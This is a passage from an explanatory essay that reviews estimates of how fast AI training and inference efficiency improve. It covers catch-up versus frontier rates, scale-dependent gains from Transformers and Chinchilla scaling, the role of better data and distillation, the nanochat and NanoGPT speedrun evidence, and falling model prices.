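Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data, though Anson Ho accepts that the argument is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill's own equations also suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. A correlation strong enough to shrink the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04 would also inflate the estimated effect of the date. If training sets grew by more than about 12% a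 year, which they almost certainly did, the true rate of progress would then be negative. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any narrow interval from this method, but it gives little support to a rate of 1.12.

### Tracking the least computation for a fixed capability

The second approach needs fewer assumptions. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each minimum score (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher picked out every model that reached it with less computation than any earlier model that had done so. A straight line fitted to these models, with computation on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly reduction in the computation needed for that score.

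The median across the minimum scores was a 16-fold reduction a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. A subjectively weighted average that favoured lines with more models was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Including different sets of models mostly gave reductions between 10-fold and 100-fold. The results for individual lines vary far more than this. The last column of the table shows how the result changes when Scher removes one record-holder at a time and recalculates the line.

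| Minimum score | Record-holders | Period | Reduction per year | Range after removing one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold | 1.2-fold to 10 million-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6-fold | 7.8-fold to 33-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold | 14-fold to 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold | 8.5-fold to 17,000-fold |
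| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold | 3,300-fold to 210,000-fold |

The absurd results come from short gaps between models. The slope of a line is the change in computation divided by the time it took, so a moderate difference between two models released close together becomes an enormous yearly rate. In an example from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, in a year. The difference arose because xAI had used more computation than it needed to, not because methods improved that much in a month.

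Each line has only three to eight record-holders, so one model that used unusually much computation at the start, or unusually little at the end, can set the slope by itself. Such models would have little effect if there were dozens of record-holders spread over many years. The line for a score of 45 begins with Grok 3, and within about a week Anthropic had released a model in the same range that used far less computation. But removing Grok 3 still leaves a reduction of more than 3,000-fold a year, so it isn't the only problem with that line.

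One commenter on Scher's post argued that two models that used a great deal of computation, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, largely determined the overall result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The median is the better figure to use because a few extreme slopes hardly affect it.

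Errors in the computation estimates are another problem. Most of the estimates are guesses by outsiders, and the method always selects the model with the lowest figure, so models with underestimated computation are more likely to become record-holders. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold a year because of a few such errors, which Scher found and corrected. Companies may also have trained their newer models with these benchmarks in mind, which would exaggerate progress. On the other hand, many proprietary models are missing because nobody has a usable estimate of their computation, and it is hard to tell how much difference that makes.

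Comparing two models from the same developer avoids some of these problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth as much computation to train as Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher. That is equivalent to a reduction of at least 40-fold a year, although Scher chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

Scher's own overall estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20-fold a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. It came with a forecast. The cheapest model to score 65 in September 2025 had taken $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, and Scher predicted that a year later the cheapest would take about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$. The sceptical commenter predicted $3 \times 10^{23}$, a 13-fold reduction, so the two disagreed much less about the next year than about the method. (No one seems to have published a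 check of the forecasts since the date passed.)

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's figures are rates of catching up, meaning how quickly the computation needed to reach a capability falls after someone first reaches it. The rate of progress at the frontier is how much new methods improve the best model that a given amount of computation can produce. Researchers usually have to extrapolate this second rate from smaller models, because nobody has trained models with older methods at today's scale.

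The two rates would be equal if every improvement saved the same proportion of computation at every scale and developers worked independently. In practice, developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, can often copy published methods, and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). The first developer to reach the goal has none of these advantages. Progress at the frontier could still be faster in some respects, since extra computation may improve the best models so little that matching even a small advance in methods would take a huge amount of it.

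The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is for the frontier. The paper combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability $C$, and then assumes that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is the training computation, $k$ is how much capability computation buys and $b$ is the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. To find $k$, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family with the same methods and data. The average was $k = 0.168$. Among the most capable models of their time, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so

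$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Better methods added about 0.3 units of capability a year at a fixed amount of computation. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for roughly half of their improvement.

The result depends heavily on $k$, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives $k = 0.20$ and a 4-fold reduction a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives $k = 0.12$ and a 20-fold reduction. A smaller $k$ means that added computation improves capability less, so more of it is needed to match the same advance in methods. Estimating $k$ from all the models with known computation lowers the result to 2.7-fold, but this is biased downward because newer models have both more computation and better methods, and the estimate attributes the gains from both to computation. A simple regression on computation and date gives 20-fold, but it also has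 difficulty separating the effects of computation from those of better methods.

The paper also tracks the least computation needed to reach a fixed capability, as Scher does. Across ten levels of capability, it finds a median gain of 10-fold a year, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold. The paper's researchers trust this method less than their main one because each trend line is based on so few models, while Scher objects that the main method relies on even fewer. Both criticisms seem right, and the two methods can't be used to check each other because they measure different things.

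Ho and colleagues' eight-month figure describes the average shift of the whole scaling curve, across models of many sizes, so it is strictly neither kind of rate. Their formula assumes the shift is the same everywhere on the curve.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that methods that became available to all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period it studies, while the computation used to train the leading models grew almost 5,000-fold. But the computation needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Part of that drop comes from picking out the most efficient individual models, much as in Scher's analysis. Still, better methods appear to have done much more to reduce the computation that existing capabilities require than to improve the leading models.

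*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that is harder to reconcile with rapid progress of either kind. The study used results from about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score developers could typically achieve with a given amount of pre-training computation. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from earlier models still described later ones almost perfectly. The limit kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. If methods were improving tenfold a year on all tasks, scores at a fixed amount of computation should have risen on most benchmarks. The gains may be concentrated in mathematics and similar subjects, in which case an index that weights these subjects heavily will show faster progress than other tests.

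### Post-training and reasoning

Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and, since 2024, to reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1, the first of these reasoning models, probably used less than 20% more training computation than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, but was much better at mathematics and science.

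In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. They fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pre-training computation for OpenAI's GPT models, used it to estimate the computation needed to match o1's score, and divided that by the computation used to train GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, the gains ranged from 1 to 100 and centred on 10. The Claude comparison assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

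The tenfold gain came in a single step, so it is little guide to a yearly rate. About half of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from letting the model think longer when it answers, rather than from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied this by another 10 to 20. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore used during inference instead. The gain also depends on the task. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, such as one that involves guessing where someone took a photograph, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

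The estimate may also be too low. The GPT models used to draw the curve improved in their methods as well as their computation, so the curve overstates the effect of computation alone. It therefore understates how much computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

Researchers can't turn isolated comparisons like these into a trend because companies rarely publish how much computation they use for post-training. Ho and Berg had too few models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to fit a curve, and no computation estimates for Google's Gemini. DeepSeek-V3 also can't serve as a baseline for its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1, so V3 had already gained something from reasoning training.

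Scher's figures include the benefits of post-training but mostly leave out the computation it used, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much computation as pre-training for most of the models, in which case the error is small. Grok 4 was an exception, and there may be others. The only yearly rate for post-training that Anson Ho could find was an informal, unexplained figure of threefold from Anthropic.

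### The overall range compared with hardware

In February 2026 Anson Ho combined all of this evidence into a best guess that the training computation needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He described the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and said the numbers might change from day to day. Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer overall estimate.

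Other estimates are lower. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli was mainly interested in how efficiently a trained model can do a fixed task and gave priority to an estimate for inference, so the lower figure is not evidence that training progress slowed during 2026.

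| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, models of many sizes | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Frontier | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fixed capability | Catching up | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, median | Catching up | 16 | 2 to 30,000 |
| Tadepalli | Inference and training combined | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
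| Anson Ho's judgement | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| AI chips (Epoch AI) | Performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.36 to 1.66 |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, the two for catching up are the spread between individual lines, and Anson Ho's is a personal judgement.

Every central estimate is well above the rate for chips. The chip figure covers only three years, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives nearly the same rate, about 1.5-fold a year, for computation per dollar over six decades. At 10-fold a year, efficiency doubles every 3.6 months, while chips take about 20 months. Over three years, better methods would give a 1,000-fold gain and better chips a 3.3-fold gain. Even at the bottom of Anson Ho's range, the gain from methods would be larger, at 8-fold.

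Training methods' lead over chips is less certain than it appears from the central estimates. At the low ends of Ho and colleagues' and Tadepalli's ranges, methods improved about as fast as chips, and Whitfill's ninefold correction, taken at face value, would mean they improved much more slowly. But Whitfill's argument concerns a fitted exponent, and some comparisons don't depend on one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho estimates from these two models that efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which is faster than chips even at the low end.

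## How much of the measured gain comes from new algorithms?

Probably only a small part of the measured gain comes from a steady flow of new algorithms. Most of it seems to come from two other sources. A few inventions save proportionally more computation in larger training runs, so their measured gain grows as developers spend more on training. Training data have also improved a lot, and most estimates count better data as better methods. How much each source contributes is unsettled, because the experiments so far have used very small models.

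### What ablations on small models found

Ho and colleagues' trend implies that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that produced this gain. (They first posted their paper in November 2025 and have since revised the numbers, so essays about it often quote different ones.)

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one part of a modern design with an older part and measure how much more computation the network then needs to reach a given loss. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

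| Change | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| Normalising the values before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a training algorithm that adapts the step size to each parameter, instead of ordinary gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position instead of the 2017 method | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU as the non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
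| Different schedules for the step size | under 1.05-fold |

Even these modest factors overstate the combined effect of the changes. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that replaces four modern components with versions close to those of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern design would need 3.55 times less computation than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. The researchers suggest that the parts of each design suit one another. An old component would therefore probably perform worse in a modern model than in an old one, so testing it in the modern model would exaggerate how much that component has improved.

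They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, using learned gates to control what it stores and discards. A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

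Some improvements are hard to test in such small networks, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, at about 2-fold. Better data might give a gain of up to 3-fold, and better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) about 1.6-fold. Multiplying all the gains together gives about 76-fold, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

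### How one old invention can give ever larger gains

The missing factor may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, tuning the step size for each design. They subtracted a loss of 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of computation $C$:

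$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

$$L_{\text{retro}} - 1.9 = 74.9\,C^{-0.089}$$

$$L_{\text{modern}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, these are straight lines whose slopes are the exponents. The horizontal distance between two lines is the compute-equivalent gain. The two Transformer lines are nearly parallel, so the improvements since 2017 save about the same proportion of computation at every scale. The LSTM line is clearly shallower, so the gain from the LSTM to either Transformer increases as computation grows.

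Suppose someone trains a retro Transformer with $C$ FLOPs, and an LSTM needs $g$ times as much computation to match it. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$g(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.089/0.067 - 1} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{-5}\, C^{\,0.33}$$

The gain therefore grows roughly as the cube root of computation:

| Transformer's computation (FLOPs) | LSTM's computation for the same loss | Gain |
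|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 14 |
| $10^{18}$ | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | 62 |
| $10^{20}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 280 |
| $10^{22}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 1,300 |

Every row compares the same two designs. If developers had invented nothing after 2017 and had only trained each new model with more computation, the measured advantage over LSTMs would still have grown from row to row. A researcher who assumed that a method's gain is the same at every scale could mistake this growth for a series of new inventions.

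### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any additional computation into a larger model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The field named this rule after Chinchilla, the model they trained to demonstrate it. Researchers later traced Kaplan's error partly to the small models in the original experiments.

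For a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give the following allocations:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 41 billion | 40 billion |
| Chinchilla | 5 billion | 320 billion |

They estimate the correction's benefit by assuming that Hoffmann's scaling law is right and calculating how much less computation the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the Kaplan rule's loss. By their formula, the saving is almost nothing at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, 3.4-fold at $10^{22}$ and about 18-fold at $10^{24}$. This is a second one-time change whose benefit grows with scale. It went unnoticed for two years, perhaps because it made little difference until training runs became large.

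The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then switched. For many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developers chose the size, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that this part of their account isn't causal evidence.

### Adding up to 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, the level that the trend for notable models had reached by 2023. (The very largest models used more.) The total gain over an LSTM at that level is about 3,360-fold:

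| Source | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The gains multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to measure each change's share. A doubling then counts the same whichever change it comes from, and the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total.

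The result corresponds to 2.1-fold progress a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenisers, many small inventions or an error in the slopes might account for the gap. According to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, the first version of the paper extended the lines to 2025 and found a gain of more than 20,000-fold, 91% of it from the same two changes. The shares barely moved in the revision, although the totals changed a good deal.

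### The rate of progress depends on the reference

A gain that grows with scale also makes "progress per year" depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that share one mixture-of-experts design but are trained with increasing amounts of computation. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and the advantage over LSTMs grows roughly as the cube root of computation, so that advantage rises by around 60% a year (they report 63%). Against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the advantage is always 2-fold, so the yearly improvement is zero.

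Both rates describe the same models. The 63% rate measures how much worse off the field would be if it had kept using LSTMs. A developer can't use it to predict how much less compute next year's training run will need, because no one was going to use an LSTM for that run anyway.

The estimate of zero improvement against dense Transformers may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2-fold, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and another that found a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. In both, the gain grows with computation. If these studies are right, these models improve even against dense Transformers, and an even larger share of total progress depends on scale.

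The comparison with Moore's law also depends on scale. For small models trained with about $10^{16}$ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms gave a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware gives over ten years with a doubling every two years. For the largest models, algorithms gave a thousands-fold gain.

This small-scale result depends on the assumptions used. With the fitted lines and the 2.6-fold gain from other changes, the total algorithmic gain is about 19-fold if the LSTM uses $10^{16}$ FLOPs, but about 36-fold if the Transformer does. The hardware gain is 45-fold rather than 32-fold if one counts all eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Including the rough estimates for data and tokenisers raises the algorithmic total to 76-fold, above both hardware figures. Algorithms and chips therefore probably improved at broadly similar rates for small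 models, and these estimates can't establish which improved faster.

### How far can anyone trust the extrapolation?

The measured difference between LSTMs and Transformers is well supported within the range of the experiments. To match a Transformer's loss of 4.4, an LSTM needed 29 times as much computation, up from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3. The fits are very close, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98. The 3,360-fold figure is much less certain because it extrapolates the LSTM line far beyond the data. The largest LSTM took roughly $10^{17}$ FLOPs to train. An LSTM that matched a 2023 model would need 3,360 times $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, or about $4 \times 10^{25}$, so the line would have to stay straight for more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

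In his essay for Epoch AI on the first version, Anson Ho wrote that even the Transformer's five orders of magnitude meant "heroically extrapolating". He also points out that the effect of scale might change with scale. The lines could bend towards each other or apart, and small runs would not show this.

Extrapolating this far makes the estimated gain very sensitive to small errors in slope. Gundlach and colleagues varied the 0.026 difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they instead held the power law's coefficient fixed. The first test is fairer because the second also changes the losses they measured. In both, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, so the breakdown of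 the gain is more robust than its total.

The measured slope for LSTMs could be wrong if the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. In their checks, LSTMs with two layers did worse than LSTMs with one at every size, and removing dropout, a technique for preventing overfitting, reduced one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes might still make the LSTM line steeper. Similarly, researchers long thought ordinary gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

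Earlier studies disagree. Several found that changing a network's design hardly changes the exponent, but a 2021 study of speech models found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for text.

Even if the slopes are right, scale dependence may not have produced Ho and colleagues' result. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Ho and colleagues' data include many models of different sizes from each year after 2018. If models trained with the same computation had stopped improving, the statistical fit should in principle have shown it. But date and computation rise together so closely in the data that the fit may not have been able to separate their effects.

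Other commenters there object that the ablations covered only a few changes, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of newer techniques. One of the paper's researchers replied that the study covers inventions only up to 2023, the same period as Ho and colleagues' estimate. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it means the 88% figure doesn't apply to progress since then.

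### Better data as the rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same collection of web pages, so they could not have detected a gain from better text. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gain comes from better text. In 2022 developers mostly trained on web pages with little filtering. They now use carefully filtered text, large amounts of synthetic data (text that other models generate), and questions and worked answers that companies pay experts to write.

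Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, which does far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although Millidge calls their architectures and training setups practically identical. Qwen3's developers used more data and chose data much closer to the skills that people test. Llama 2 might still do better on material that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge also cites spending on data from Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data to AI companies and each had revenue of about $1 billion.

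The example is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because training on more tokens also takes more computation, which efficiency estimates should already subtract. Millidge admits presenting no detailed evidence and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes".

The data explanation also fits some measurements better than others. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed bodies of text, and Steven Byrnes argues in a comment below *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data help only slightly on such a measure. Benchmarks test the skills that developers now collect data for. Better data are therefore a weak explanation for the 22,000-fold estimate but a good one for the faster rates that researchers get from benchmark scores, such as Scher's 16-fold a year.

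Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same amount of computation, to see directly whether the new recipes or the new data matter more. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published such an experiment in September 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. They trained combinations of these with up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

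| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Reduction in computation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Data, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. UltraFineWeb comes from a much larger web crawl, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the text that improves models most. On the logarithmic scale used in Gundlach and colleagues' table, data account for about two-thirds of the two separate gains.

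Multiplying the separate gains again overstates the joint gain, since 12 times 3.7 is 44 and the measured total was about 15. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. Evidently, savings in computation don't necessarily multiply even when the effects on scores are mostly independent. The joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is far below most estimates of training progress and only a little above the 1.49-fold rate for chips.

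This is the best evidence so far for the data explanation, but it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because it starts in 2019, after the switch from LSTMs, and stops at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, where the Chinchilla correction adds almost nothing. Patel and Han also point out that much research on models goes into keeping large training runs stable and feasible, which a small experiment can't measure.

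Their choice of benchmarks matters too. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English. Filtering may help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Forethought cites a paper which claims that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite an older comparison at larger scale, in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOPs, although its researchers reported a 10-fold gain for their own new dataset.

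### Distillation

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and Anson Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. The standard early example of distillation is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% as much computation to train.

That figure leaves out the computation needed to train BERT before it could be distilled. Distillation therefore makes it faster to match the best existing models but doesn't by itself improve on them.

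It is less clear that distillation can keep producing gains year after year. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that it is a one-time improvement, because once every small model is distilled, small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher model produces a better student of the same size, so a developer can match last year's performance with a smaller student each year. Both points seem right. The saving recurs only as long as someone keeps training better teachers, and the cost of that training is counted separately from the student's.

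Distillation probably can't explain all of the measured gain. Anson Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still found very fast progress.

### Nanochat and the NanoGPT speedrun

The explanations can be compared using GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was on OpenAI's founding team, trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. He used nanochat, a small open-source training program. The run took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73, according to Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026). The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

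Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the gain between them. Byrnes suggested a split:

| Source | Byrnes's rough guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Optimisation of the code for the chips | 2.5-fold |
| Better data | 8-fold |

These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit that total. Byrnes did not test them and has no experience training language models. The hardware figure assumes that FLOPs per dollar grew 30% a year. At Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49% a year, hardware would account for a 16-fold gain, leaving only 37-fold for everything else.

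The one piece of direct evidence about the data comes from nanochat, whose contributors changed its training set to Nvidia's ClimbMix in March 2026. The leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* documentation shows that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37-fold gain within weeks from a single change of dataset. The two previous improvements, lower-precision arithmetic with a slightly larger model and then larger batches, had together reduced the time only from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. The new dataset brought the cost of matching GPT-2 down to about $48.

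The NanoGPT speedrun removes data from the comparison. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset, using eight H100 chips, as fast as they can. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from an AI coding tool, METR then classified each record by where its main idea came from:

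| Origin of the idea | Contribution to the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6-fold |

Most of the 31-fold gain therefore came from adopting known methods, and new inventions made up about 14% of it on a logarithmic scale. One of these inventions, the training algorithm Muon, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2. The speedrun is a poor guide to the yearly rate because it started from an inefficient program. Two analyses that METR cites measure from GPT-2's original training in 2019, and both estimate a gain in FLOPs of about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. One of them, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), finds that most of the reduction in training time came from needing fewer FLOPs and only a small part from better use of the chips.

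With data and model size fixed, algorithms have improved slightly faster than chips. The rate is much slower than the several-fold yearly progress that researchers infer from published models. But it is faster than the 1.24-fold a year that Patel and Han found for model recipes, perhaps because speedrun contestants tune every detail for one small model and one target. Such tuning doesn't always carry over to other models. Karpathy found that some of the speedrun techniques failed in nanochat, and that settings tuned on a small version of nanochat did not suit a larger one.

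### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of scale dependence is to train larger LSTMs. According to the fitted lines, an LSTM needs about $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs to match a retro Transformer trained with $10^{18}$. If the gain stayed at the 14-fold that the lines give for $10^{16}$, about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ would be enough. Nanochat's training run uses about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, so a single run of this size is cheap. The main costs would be tuning the LSTM well enough for a fair comparison and its slow token-by-token training.

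Patel and Han's experiment would be more informative if it included several larger budgets, an LSTM recipe, and synthetic data. The recipe's share of the gain should rise with the budget if scale dependence matters most, but data should still contribute more than the recipe at larger scales if data quality matters most. Researchers would also need to measure every model's benchmark scores and its loss on fixed text, including skills and kinds of text that no developer has targeted. A gain that appears only on popular benchmarks would suggest better-targeted data.

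Progress made while training computation stays flat can help separate gains that depend on scale from those that don't, because scale-dependent methods give no additional gain if scale doesn't change. In February 2026, Anson Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data explain this more easily than scale does, though he expects that both matter and isn't sure that they together account for the whole trend.

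## How fast is the price of running a model falling, and why?

The price of a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen roughly 3- to 12-fold a year since 2024, much faster than chips have improved. Few customers' bills have fallen this fast, because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and customers keep moving to more capable ones. Better methods probably account for about a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest.

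### Four things that "price" can mean

Developers usually charge for inference by the token, with one price for the text a customer sends (input) and a higher one for the text the model writes (output). When people discuss the price of running a model, they may mean:

- the price per token of one product
- the price of a fixed capability, from whichever model provides it most cheaply (the quality-adjusted price)
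- the cost of the best performance available at the time
- the provider's own cost of running the model.

A model's price and the cost of serving it can move separately. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three related models, by about 80%. It cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20% and left the flagship Sol's unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). But by OpenAI's estimate, rewriting its low-level code reduced the cost of serving the model by only 20%. Unless OpenAI now sells Luna at a loss, it must have had a wide margin before or found other large savings.

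A price per token also isn't the price of a task, which depends on how many tokens $T$ the task takes:

$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{in}} T_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}} T_{\text{out}}$$

In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same standard price per token as its predecessor but a new tokeniser. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows model prices, found that the new tokeniser split an English document into 42% more tokens and a Python file into 27% more, so both inputs cost more at the standard price.

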